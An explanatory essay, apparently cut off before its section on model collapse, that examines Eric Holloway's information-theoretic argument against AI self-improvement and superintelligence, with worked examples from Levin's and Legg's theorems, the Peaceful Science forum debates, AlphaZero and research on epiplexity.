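# Eric Holloway's conservation-of-information argument against AI self-improvement and superintelligence

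## What does Holloway argue?

Eric Holloway, an American computer engineer, has made a conservation-of-information argument against artificial superintelligence in a series of short articles since 2018. He argues that computation can copy, rearrange or lose information but cannot create it. If he is right, a program can neither improve itself without limit nor overtake the people who wrote it. He aims the argument at recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which builds a better one in turn. Many people who expect superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability at most intellectual tasks, think it will come about this way. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the name "the Singularity" for the upheaval that would follow.

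Holloway holds a master's degree in computer science from the Air Force Institute of Technology and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Baylor University, and he has served as a captain in the US Air Force. He is a Senior Fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which is part of the Discovery Institute. The institute is the leading American organisation in the intelligent design movement, whose members hold that living things were designed by a mind. Holloway says in *An Artificial Controversy* that his interest began when he was thinking of becoming an atheist and came across the design theorist William Dembski's claim that information theory can demonstrate design. He then spent two and a half years on information theory under Robert Marks, his doctoral adviser and a co-author of Dembski's. Most of his writing on AI has appeared on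 the center's website, Mind Matters.

### Three measures of information

Holloway's articles use the word "information" for several different quantities, and much depends on which one he has in hand.

Shannon entropy, named after Claude Shannon, belongs to a source of messages and not to any single message. If a source X produces the outcome x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

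the average number of bits needed to report what came out. One flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so 1,000 flips have 1,000 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits a flip. A machine that can only print zeros has none, because nobody needs to be told what it printed. Entropy is blind to pattern, though: a fair coin produces 1,000 heads in a row exactly as often as it produces any particular jumble. Holloway makes the point with toothpicks in Mind Matters' *How Can We Measure Meaningful Information?* (2018). Thirteen toothpicks that spell the word PICK carry no more Shannon information than thirteen toothpicks in a heap, if the two arrangements are equally probable.

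Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), applies to a single string x. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, however long that program takes to run. For 1,000 zeros, the program amounts to "print 0 a thousand times", which takes a few dozen bits. For a typical record of 1,000 coin flips, the program has to contain the record itself, so K(x) is about 1,000. This is because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one record in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the record.

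Noise scores highest on both measures, which makes neither of them much use as a measure of knowledge. The third quantity compares two strings. Leonid Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), gives algorithmic mutual information as

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both strings. The result is the number of bits saved by describing x and y together instead of separately. Let x be a record of 1,000 coin flips. If y is a copy of x, one program of about 1,000 bits yields both, and the mutual information is about 1,000 bits. The same goes if y is x with every 0 and 1 swapped. If y records 1,000 fresh flips, nothing is saved and the figure is close to zero. It is also close to zero if y is 1,000 zeros, since a string that takes so few bits to describe has almost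 nothing to share. The string y is the target, the thing that x is or is not informative about.

### From Levin's law to the Singularity

In August 2018 Holloway presented his argument as a fairy tale in the Mind Matters article *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?* An inventor offers a king a machine that will produce new inventions forever by combining rules with randomness. The king's adviser supposes that the shortest possible recipe for the machine has 100 lines. After 1,000 inventions, each with some element that none of the others contains, the shortest recipe for the whole collection must have at least 1,000 lines. But the 100-line machine produced the collection, so 100 lines were enough, and the inventor's claim leads to a contradiction. Holloway takes the tale to show that "Computers can never originate, they only regurgitate."

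The adviser's reasoning works for a machine that only follows rules, because a program is itself a description of whatever it prints. But it fails for the machine in the story, which can also use randomness. A two-line program that records coin flips will soon print a string that no two-line program could describe. Holloway therefore needs a theorem that covers chance as well as rules.

Levin's law of independence conservation is such a theorem. Computation, randomness, or a combination of them cannot be expected to raise a string's algorithmic mutual information with a fixed target, beyond small error terms. Holloway also calls this the law of information non-growth, as in Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (2018). The coin-flipping program escapes the adviser's objection because its output is long and patternless, but Levin's law still limits it because that output provides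 no information about an independently chosen target.

Two of Holloway's 2018 articles build on Levin's law. According to Mind Matters's summary, "Artificial intelligence is impossible" argues that no combination of randomness and determinism can create mutual information, so no AI can create it either, and researchers who hope to reproduce human intelligence in a program must fail. "Does information theory support design in nature?" argues that intelligence can create information and computation cannot, so human help will make computers perform better. The first article depends on this claim, because if people could not create information either, the law would limit them in the same way as their machines. As evidence that people can create information, Holloway cites "human computation", the practice at firms such as Google and Amazon of using human judgements to improve search and recommendation.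 This evidence is weak, because people would improve a program's results just as well if they were themselves computers with different data.

Holloway applied the law to AI most fully in *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?*, published by Mind Matters in February 2019. He restates the law there in less technical terms, saying that no program should be able to generate information that its authors did not already write into it. From this he infers that no program can discover mathematical truths "outside the limits of its code", or invent a mechanical device that its code does not already imply. He finds many innovations in human history hard to explain as implicit in the brain or the environment, and concludes that the mind has access to something beyond randomness and computation. His restatement goes further than the theorem, because Levin's inequality compares the information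 about a target before and after processing, and Holloway himself equates that quantity with mathematical discoveries and inventions.

These articles deal with human-like AI. Holloway's argument about the Singularity uses Shannon's theory instead. In *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (Mind Matters, January 2019), he responded to Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will keep increasing exponentially. He wrote that past progress does not prove that progress can continue. A driver can head from Maryland towards Britain, but will have to stop at the Atlantic. He attributed AI's recent progress to faster processors and larger datasets, since the basic techniques were decades old. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, came out of control theory in the 1960s.

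He then applied the data processing inequality, under which processing a dataset X cannot increase the information it holds about some quality Y. AI is a form of processing, so an AI system can at best preserve the information already in its data. This alone does not limit self-improvement, and Holloway did not claim that it did. He inferred that "in order to increase information, we must increase data", and for the sake of argument he allowed an unlimited supply of it. On his account, AI is then limited by how fast computers can process the data. That speed depends on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and transistors cannot keep shrinking forever. Intel had already delayed its next generation of chips from 2016 to late 2017. Holloway therefore expected AI's progress to stop or to run into ever-diminishing returns, and he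 concluded that "unlimited self-improving AI is impossible".

Holloway's claim of impossibility thus depends on a forecast about the chip industry. The inequality shows only that the information has to come from somewhere, and Holloway allows that a system can get more of it. Without the forecast, his article does not rule out continued improvement by a system that keeps collecting data. Even with the forecast, his argument supports only diminishing returns, which is a weaker conclusion than impossibility.

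By June 2023 the chips had dropped out of the argument. Holloway, in *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, starts from a dataset D that people have made. A training algorithm T turns D into a model, T(D), and a generating function G turns the model into new text or images, G(T(D)). He then applies a standard result: passing a random variable through a function never increases its entropy, provided that the function adds no randomness of its own. The reason is that a function can merge outcomes but cannot split them. Two flips of a fair coin have 2 bits of entropy. Count the heads, and the outcomes heads-tails and tails-heads become one, which leaves 1.5 bits. Applied twice, the result gives

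H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D).

Each round of training and generating can therefore lose information but never gain it. Holloway writes that AI "is forever indebted to human content creators" and calls the Singularity a "mathematically refuted religion".

This is his boldest conclusion, and he draws it from the crudest of the three measures. Entropy measures how varied the possible outputs are, not whether any of them is true or useful. Holloway draws this distinction himself in Mind Matters' *Can Free Will Really Be a Scientific Idea?*, noting that a lot of information implies a lot of entropy but not the reverse. So a cap on a model's entropy does not by itself limit what the model can work out. The chain of inequalities also starts from a single dataset and never adds to it, so Holloway has dropped the 2019 concession without rebutting it.

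How much that matters depends on what believers in the Singularity are claiming. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026), which makes a related argument, points out that strong versions of the hypothesis assume a system that needs less and less human or environmental input as it improves. The share of its training signal that comes from outside, written αₜ, shrinks towards zero. Holloway's closed loop is a fair model of such a system. He has since made the same connection in a later article, which Mind Matters summarises as arguing that AIs without human input are no "independent superintellects" because they undergo model collapse, the decay that sets in when models train on their own output. The 2023 inequality does not describe a system that runs experiments or takes measurements.

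Holloway relies on Levin's law to argue that computers cannot match the human mind, but he relies on Shannon when he attacks the Singularity. None of these articles applies Levin's law to superintelligence by name, so readers have to combine separate writings to get the full argument from Levin's law to a limit on self-improving machines.

### Roots in the intelligent design debate

Holloway first used these theorems against evolution. He reasoned that if chance and natural law cannot create information, the information in living things must have some other source, which he took to be intelligence. He then extended the argument to computers because computation also combines rules and chance.

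Dembski's "conservation of information" is a different result from Levin's. Its mature form, which Dembski developed with Marks in 2009 and 2010, concerns the success of searches. Chen and Díaz-Pachón (2025), in *Conserved active information*, define the central quantity, active information, as log(P₂/P₁), where P₁ is the probability that a blind search hits its target and P₂ the probability that an assisted search does. For example, if one card among 1,024 wins a prize, a blind guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. A hint that narrows the choice to four cards raises the chance to 1 in 4, which is 256 times higher, or 8 bits of active information. According to the conservation law, as Mind Matters (2020) states it, no combination of random and deterministic processes can be expected to produce positive active information. Under this law, a good search can exist, but finding one is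 no easier than finding the target.

Levin's theorem concerns the information that one string carries about another, and involves no search, success rate or blind-search baseline. Holloway treats it as closely related to Dembski's conservation of information, and describes Dembski's "complex specified information" as a refined form of mutual information. But proving one does not prove the other. In The Panda's Thumb's *Eric Holloway needs our help* (2018), the population geneticist Joe Felsenstein objected that Dembski's original 2002 law let the target change from one generation to the next, when the question was whether evolution could approach a fixed target. Levin's theorem avoids this defect because its target is fixed. Felsenstein also noted that the 2009 argument no longer ruled out success by natural selection, but attributed it to information already present in the environment. Holloway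 similarly attributes AI's success to information from programmers and datasets.

Felsenstein asked in *Eric Holloway Needs Help Again* (The Panda's Thumb, March 2019) why an algorithmic measure of information should have any bearing on an organism's fitness. The same question arises for machines. To get from Levin's law to a limit on intelligence, Holloway has to assume that a more intelligent system must hold more information of the kind the law conserves, and he never argues for this. He is more open about his reasoning on humans. In the 2018 forum debate *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, he said he was arguing by definition and defined intelligence as whatever can create specified information from scratch. His opponents replied that nobody had shown humans to be intelligent in that sense.

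### The argument in steps

With the unstated assumption written in as premise 4, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every AI system is a computation, a combination of fixed rules and chance.
2. No combination of rules and chance can increase the information that a string or dataset carries about an independent target.
3. An AI system that receives nothing from outside therefore never holds more information than its human makers put into its program and its training data.
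4. A more intelligent system must hold more of this information than a less intelligent one.
5. New data can add information, but only as fast as processors can handle it, and processors will stop improving.
6. Human minds can create information, so they are not computations.
7. Conclusion: no machine can improve itself without limit, and no machine can overtake its human makers.

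## What do the theorems say about creating information?

The mathematical part of Holloway's argument is its second premise, that rules and chance cannot add information about an independent target. He draws on three theorems to support it. All are true, but they concern different quantities and hold under different conditions.

### Entropy and random numbers

Holloway's 2023 article relies on the bound H(F(X)) ≤ H(X), which holds only if the function F adds no randomness of its own. If F also reads random numbers R, one outcome of X can lead to many outputs. The output is then a function of X and R together, and the bound becomes

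H(F(X, R)) ≤ H(X) + H(R).

Suppose a dataset is a single bit that records whether a barometer fell overnight, with 0 and 1 equally likely. A program prints that bit and then the results of ten coin flips. The dataset has 1 bit of entropy and the output has 11, because 2,048 outputs are equally likely.

This matters for Holloway's chain of inequalities, which treats training and generation as deterministic. In practice, developers start a neural network from random weights, shuffle its training examples, and usually have it choose each word of its output partly at random. Holloway could reply that most of these random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long, random-looking sequence. A 64-bit seed adds at most 64 bits of entropy, however many numbers the generator produces, and a seed fixed in advance adds none. With a fixed seed, his inequality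 holds exactly, but it still limits only entropy. The ten coin flips raised the entropy of the barometer program's output elevenfold but didn't help predict rain.

### Information about a chosen quantity

The data processing inequality deals with this problem by measuring information about something in particular. Call it Y. Carnegie Mellon University's statistics notes define the Shannon mutual information between X and Y as

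I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. It is zero if X and Y are independent, in which case X is useless for predicting Y. Let Y be rain, with a probability of one half, and let the barometer be right nine times in ten. The barometer bit then carries about 0.53 bits of information about rain. The 11-bit output also carries 0.53 bits, because the coins have nothing to do with the weather.

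In general, if a program turns X into Z and has no other access to Y, then I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). The proof counts the information that X and Z jointly carry about Y in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(Z; Y | X) = I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y | Z).

Here I(Z; Y | X) is the information Z adds about Y when X is already known. It is zero because Z was made from X and perhaps some unrelated random numbers. The last term cannot be negative, so I(Z; Y) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

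This theorem, unlike the entropy bound, still holds when the program uses random numbers. It no longer holds if the program has a second source of data, such as a rain gauge, because Z can then carry more information about rain than the barometer bit did. Holloway accepted this in 2019 when he wrote that more information requires more data.

### Levin's two inequalities

Shannon's measures need probabilities, which makes them awkward for mathematical facts. The millionth prime number has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero and no dataset has any Shannon information about it. Levin's theorem applies to individual strings and needs no probabilities for the target.

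Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, gives one inequality for computation and another for chance. For a program A that turns a string a into A(a), and any target b,

I(A(a) : b) ≤ I(a : b) + O(1).

The O(1) is a constant that depends on the complexity of the program A but not on a or b. Epstein (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Information Between Probabilities*, writes this dependence as K(A), the length of the program's shortest description. The term is necessary because a program could contain b and print it whatever the input, so its output would have K(b) bits of information about b even if its input had none. The term is negligible for a short program, but a program that takes a million bits to describe could add up to a million bits of information.

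Running a program repeatedly does not get around the limit, because "Run A a million times" is itself a program only a few dozen bits longer than A.

To see why the inequality holds, write c for the output A(a), and suppose at first that the program keeps a as well. Anyone who has a and A can recompute c, so a and c together take at most about K(A) bits more to describe than a alone. The pair therefore shares at most K(A) bits more with b than a did. Now throw a away. Given the shortest program for c, it takes K(a, c) − K(c) further bits to produce a, and K(b, c) − K(c) further bits to produce b. Up to a constant, then,

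K(a, b, c) ≤ K(a, c) + K(b, c) − K(c),

which rearranges to I(c : b) ≤ I((a, c) : b). Discarding a has not increased the information about b. This may look too obvious to need a proof, but Levin points out that the inequality fails for the measure of shared information that Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1965, even if A does nothing except cut a in half.

The second inequality covers a random string w, drawn from a distribution that a computer can calculate:

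I((a, w) : b) ≤ I(a : b) + log₂ t(w) + O(1).

The function t depends on a and b, and its average over the random draws is at most 1, so it can reach 2ᵏ in at most one draw in 2ᵏ. Random input therefore adds k bits of information about b with a probability of at most about 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 bits, that is at most about one in a million, up to a constant factor. This is about the chance of guessing 20 bits of a password, a comparison Levin uses for one of his own targets.

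Epstein reproduces a short proof. Write m(x) for a quantity close to 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, which behaves like a probability. Adding w to a multiplies 2ᴵ, where I is the information about b, by

m(a, b, w) m(a) / [m(a, w) m(a, b)].

A computable random process that starts from a produces w with probability at most a constant times m(a, w)/m(a). Multiplying this bound by 2 to the power of the gain cancels most of the terms and leaves a constant times m(a, b, w)/m(a, b). Summed over every possible w, this is at most a constant, because the triples that contain a and b cannot have much more total probability than the pair (a, b). The average of 2 to the power of the gain is therefore bounded, so large gains must be rare.

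Holloway explained the result in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles* as a statement about expected gains. He wrote that coin flips could always produce the missing information by luck, but a process that recognises a lucky result and keeps it must already have that information. This is correct if the process runs on its own. A program that flips coins until it produces b must contain a test for b, and the test counts towards K(A). If the test comes from outside, it is extra input, and the calculation must include it in a.

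### Simulations with compressed strings

Holloway argued over the theorem for months in 2018 on Peaceful Science, a forum on science and religion that the computational biologist Joshua Swamidass founded. His opponents mostly accepted the theorem but disputed whether it had any bearing on evolution.

In August, Holloway posted as EricMH in the thread *The EricMH Information Argument and Simulation*. He let X be an early simple organism, Y a later complex one and E the evolutionary process. From I(X : Y) ≥ I(E(X) : Y) he concluded that evolution "doesn't provide any help in turning X into Y". He then proposed a computer test in which X, Y and E would be random strings and E(X) would be X with its bits flipped wherever E had a 1.

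No program can calculate K(x) for every string, so Holloway used a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which shortens a file by exploiting repetition. He estimated the information two strings share by adding their compressed lengths and subtracting the compressed length of the two joined together. In the control run, the estimates violated his inequality 30 per cent of the time. Holloway replied that this fitted his prediction, since the inequality held more often than not, and he had attributed the violations to chance. That explanation is reasonable, because the true values on both sides are close to zero, so an error of a few bits can determine whether the inequality appears to hold. He also accepted that evolution might increase the estimated information, and that the estimated information might be the only kind that mattered.

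Holloway reported a revised experiment in *Eric Holloway: Wrap up Experiment on Mutual Information*. If compression made a string longer, his new program left it uncompressed and added one bit to mark it as incompressible. The program also subtracted one bit from each estimate of shared information. With these changes, his first two tests succeeded every time. He inferred that random strings never produce a positive estimate, so a positive estimate must indicate real algorithmic mutual information, which chance and computation cannot create. He said the most likely source was a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program ever stops.

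Swamidass reran the code and found that the estimate was zero for a trivial reason. The compressor turned every random 1,000-bit string into 1,001 bits and each joined pair into 2,001 bits, so the estimate was 1,001 + 1,001 − 2,001 − 1 = 0 whatever the strings were. Even a random string compared with itself scored zero, although the right answer is about 1,000 bits.

He then replaced the compressor with gzip, a common file-compression program that does detect repeated strings. The test now found that a string shared information with itself in every trial. But Holloway's predicted inequality held in only 60 per cent of trials with random strings, and in none when X and Y both consisted entirely of 1s. The test also found shared information between two independent random strings every time.

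Holloway found a bug in the self-comparison, which had compared two different strings. Swamidass fixed it and got the same results. Holloway had also said that his compressor would detect a repeated string if the string was long enough. Later in the thread, Swamidass tried 10,000 bits and still got zero. Holloway then estimated that the strings would need to be about a trillion bits long.

Holloway's better objection was that gzip adds some overhead to any file it cannot compress. If the overhead is h bits, two unrelated strings of n bits become n + h bits each when compressed separately and 2n + h bits when compressed together, so the formula gives h bits of shared information when there are none. This explains why independent strings scored above zero, and it undermines using gzip to show that the inequality fails.

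Each man's criticism of the other's estimator was correct. A compressor gives only an upper limit on K(x), because it may have missed a shorter program. Mutual information is the sum of two such quantities minus a third, so upper limits on all three do not limit it in either direction. Holloway accepted that his estimate could therefore be zero for strings that did share information, but not that it could be too high. Given two copies of the first million digits of π, a compressor that detects repeats but has no formula for π would estimate over three million bits of shared information. The true figure is the length of a short program that calculates π. Holloway wanted a positive estimate to prove real mutual information, but that would require a lower limit on the complexity of each string, which a compressor cannot provide.

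None of this counts against Levin's theorem, which is true of the strings whether or not anyone can measure them. Swamidass went too far in the other direction when he said in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* that the law "does not apply in any empirical context". Holloway was right to ask how that would follow from the fact that no program can calculate K.

### Copying a string

A simpler objection weakened the argument more. It starts with a computer memory that holds a random 1,000-bit string r in one half and 1,000 zeros in the other. A one-line program that overwrites the zeros with a copy of r raises the mutual information between the halves from almost nothing to about 1,000 bits, without using chance. If the program had first generated r by flipping coins, it would have needed no input, and r could have been as long as the memory allowed.

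If the target is an independent 1,000-bit string b, the memory has almost no information about b before the copying. Afterwards, its two copies of the same string still take about 1,000 bits to describe, and about 2,000 together with b, so the information about b is roughly 1,000 + 1,000 − 2,000 = 0 bits.

The same holds if the target is r. The whole memory has 1,000 bits of information about r both before and after the copying. The second half alone went from zero to 1,000, but only because the program read the first half, which is therefore part of the input. Levin's inequality compares everything the program read with what it produced, for a fixed target. It does not limit how much information two of the program's outputs share.

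"Computation cannot create information" is therefore false in general. It is true if "information" means information about a target fixed in advance, and if the total includes whatever the process takes in and whatever its program already contains. In February 2019, Holloway wrote less technically that no program should be able to generate information its authors did not write into it, but this version does not specify a target.

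One participant in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles* had raised the copying problem with examples from nature. Water molecules are nearly identical and so share a great deal of information, and one fire can start another much like it. The participant argued that if mutual information required intelligence, all matter would be designed. Holloway conceded that duplication seemed to contradict the law and promised a formal answer. He answered that the copying function F needs the information in the original A to make the copy B, so that I(F : A) ≥ I(B : A). But F is a one-line instruction that works on any string. As the user dga471 pointed out in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway*, F shares almost no information with A, while B shares all of A's information.

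Holloway tried again in October, this time counting A as part of the function's input. The function and A together have exactly as much information about A as A has about itself, so he concluded that replication creates no mutual information. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't address his critics' question, which was about the information that two copies share. The user glipsnort argued that such correlations are everywhere in nature. The temperatures on neighbouring streets rise and fall together because they have the same causes, and the more strictly a cause determines its effects, the more those effects have in common. "Mutual information exists, and has to exist, because of determinism," glipsnort wrote. For a time Holloway accepted an awkward consequence of his view, saying that even duplication appeared to need some kind of intelligent design.

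Later in the thread, he agreed that the copying argument disproved his "overly broad statement that only intelligence can create any MI" (mutual information). He wrote that he had misapplied the law because "I neglected the independence criterion". His revised claim was that intelligence is needed if the target is independent. He regarded this as a concession about his own use of intelligent design, not about intelligent design itself.

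He also said that copying would create mutual information in a genome only if the genome had started out completely random. Swamidass disagreed, and the definition supports him, because the mutual information between a string and its copy depends on how complex the string is, not where it came from. If the shortest description of an encyclopaedia takes a billion bits, two copies of it share a billion bits.

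Holloway and his critics then disagreed about which real-world targets are independent. Holloway thought that an organism's DNA and its environment were "pretty independent". His critics replied that natural selection makes them depend on each other, because the environment affects which variants survive. In *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway*, another participant was willing to grant that the total information in a deterministic system never increases. But that system would have to include everything that affects the DNA, from the rest of the organism to the sun, and the theorem does not prevent a small part of the system from gaining information from the rest.

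## Does the law stop a machine from improving itself?

Levin's theorem limits what a process can learn about an independent target from a given input. To derive a limit on self-improvement from this, Holloway must also assume that the AI system is closed, meaning it receives nothing from outside once it starts, and that a more capable system must hold more algorithmic information. Board games are a good test of both assumptions because a program can play them without any data about the world.

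### Perfect play from a short program

A noughts-and-crosses program that knows only the rules can pick legal moves at random, but it will usually lose to an attentive child. With a few more lines of code, it can follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and mark each final position as a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards to label the earlier positions. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and otherwise drawn. By using these labels to choose its moves, the program never loses, though it has received no data and its code is only slightly longer.

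Let the target b be the complete table of best moves, and let r be the rules. A short search program turns r into b, so describing both takes hardly more bits than describing r alone, and K(r, b) ≈ K(r). Then

I(r : b) = K(r) + K(b) − K(r, b) ≈ K(b),

which is as much information as any string can have about b. By this measure the random player already had everything there is to know about perfect play. Levin's theorem rules out any further increase, but the program did not need one to become unbeatable.

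The same search would play perfect chess. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, so the full table of best chess moves has a Kolmogorov complexity of only a few thousand bits. A mediocre player with thousands of arbitrary habits could easily have a higher one. Chess is hard because the search takes so long. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the program, not its running time, so it makes almost no distinction between having the rules of chess and having the best move in every position.

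### AlphaZero

No one can run the full search, but a machine can still turn computation into skill. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned chess from the rules, without human games. Its neural network took a position as input and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move in training, AlphaZero used the network to guide a search of 800 continuations, which usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. The rules determined the result at the end of the game. Training then adjusted the network to predict that result and to favour the moves the search had favoured, and the adjusted network played the next games.

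AlphaZero started from random play. In nine hours it played 44 million games against itself, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate them and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016. In a 100-game match the finished version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It had also found the twelve most popular human openings by itself.

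If the random choices came from a seeded generator and the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, then the rules, the training program and the seed are enough to reproduce all of the trained network's tens of millions of numbers. In that case, the network's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, and hardly higher at the end of training than at the start.

Holloway could correctly reply that, in Levin's sense, AlphaZero's information came from the people who wrote the rules and the training program. But he concluded that machines cannot overtake their makers, and AlphaZero plays chess far better than the people who built it. Its self-improvement was narrow, though, because it improved its network but not its training algorithm. The example also depends on the rules of chess, which score every game without error. Some other tasks, such as checking a formal proof, can be scored this way, but most cannot.

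Many tasks depend on facts that computation alone cannot supply, such as whether a new drug works. A closed system could not solve these tasks, but a machine does not have to be closed. Laboratory results would give it new data, which Holloway allowed for in Mind Matters in 2019.

### Must a better program be more complex?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, answered an earlier version of the argument in 2008 in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepted that a closed system without true randomness cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity. His example was a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, makes them compete and prints the winner, which is no more complex than the program. But he rejected the inference from a limit on complexity to a limit on ability. He pointed out that a machine could raise its complexity by taking in "a bucket of random bits" and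 be no better at mathematics.

Yudkowsky's main example is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, develops science and spreads between galaxies. By definition, the civilisation's complexity is at most about 400 bits. The person who wrote the program is far more complex, because specifying one particular brain takes many more bits, but the civilisation would be much more powerful. He also doubted that information from outside would help a machine much with mathematics. He argued that a closed machine with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have had, along with its own reactions, and learn whatever mathematics those experiences would have taught it.

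These thought experiments assume unlimited memory and time, so they aren't evidence that a real machine will improve itself. But they do show that a system with low complexity can have great ability. Yudkowsky accepted that closed systems have a limit, but he thought it was very high. His example of a task beyond that limit was finding the longest that a machine with 100 internal states can run before stopping.

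Anton Troynikov later made a similar argument on Twitter. He defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions and reasoned that a program which predicts more of the world must be more complex. To improve itself, a program p₁ would have to output a program p₂ more complex than itself, which he thought impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputed the claim that better prediction requires higher complexity. An ideal reasoner could be a short program that updates a simple starting assumption as evidence arrives, while a poor reasoner takes extra bits to describe because its mistakes must be specified too.

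A commenter gave a more everyday example. Suppose p₁ predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by connecting a hundred recorded points, while p₂ uses the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program is shorter and more accurate.

Other commenters found a more defensible version of Troynikov's argument. If p₁ is the shortest program that reaches its level of accuracy, then any more accurate program must be at least as long. This is true, but it applies only to a program that can't be shortened without becoming less accurate, and an AI system written by people is very unlikely to be one. Holloway's premise about information and ability has the same weakness, since it doesn't account for how much a program can improve without becoming more complex.

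### Legg's theorem

Closed self-improvement nevertheless has a mathematical limit, which combines two results. The first, which underlies Holloway's fairy tale about the inventor, is that a program p cannot output a program q with K(q) greater than K(p) by more than a constant. Random bits could make q longer, but they are no more useful here than in Yudkowsky's bucket.

The second comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next bit. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least about n.

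The proof builds an infinite sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor p guesses after seeing the earlier bits, so p gets every bit wrong. A program that generates this sequence needs only p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) plus a constant. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, so K(p) must be at least n minus a constant.

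A closed program of k bits can therefore never build a predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity much above k. Legg extended the point to reinforcement learners, which learn to act by pursuing rewards, because they also have to predict. This supports a ceiling better than anything in Holloway's articles about the Singularity, because it connects complexity to an ability.

That result depends mostly on the word "every", though. Legg showed that a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn sequences of any complexity, as long as they end in an unbroken run of 0s. He also showed that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence that a program can compute in reasonable time, which allows almost 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and keeps those whose output matches so far. It uses the first program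 left on its list to predict the next bit, and eventually settles on a correct one.

The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are thus practically impossible to compute. A machine could fail on all of them and still outperform people at science, engineering and chess. Legg's small predictor is far too slow to serve as a design for such a machine, since after 100 bits it would already need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. If anything limits a self-improving machine in practice, it is much more likely to be computing power than algorithmic information. Holloway also pointed to computing power in 2019, when he argued from the end of Moore's law.

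### Information for a learner with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that takes computing power into account. They accept the theorems that Holloway relies on, but argue that these look paradoxical because they assume an observer with unlimited computation. The rules of chess and a trained AlphaZero are nearly equivalent for such an observer, but any other observer would need thousands of chip-hours to get from the rules to the trained system.

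Their definition starts with a random variable X and a time limit T. Among all probability models that can run within T, take the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record X with the program's help, so it measures how much of X the program cannot predict. For the best program, the first term is the "epiplexity" of X, the amount of structure the learner can extract, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either.

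Deterministic processing can add information on measures that account for limited computing time. A pseudorandom generator's output cannot have more Shannon entropy than its seed. But if a secure generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, no fast program can distinguish the output from coin flips, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The added information is only noise, so a better test is whether computation can also create structure.

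Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 according to their neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon learned all there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random data. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost equally short and did the same amount of computation, but only one produced much that a model could learn.

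In another experiment, the team trained some models on chess games recorded as the moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first, which makes the moves harder to predict. Reordering adds no Shannon information, but the models trained on the harder order extracted more structure. They later did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

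This work doesn't refute Levin's theorem, because epiplexity is not information about a fixed target. It also doesn't show that any particular machine will improve. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may extract a lot of structure that is useless for its task. Their proofs also assume that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which nobody has proved. Even with that assumption, the amount of structure they can prove to exist grows only with the logarithm of the data's length, so the case for large gains depends on the experiments. Those experiments do undermine the claim that processing a dataset can never give a learner more to learn.

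### Model collapse

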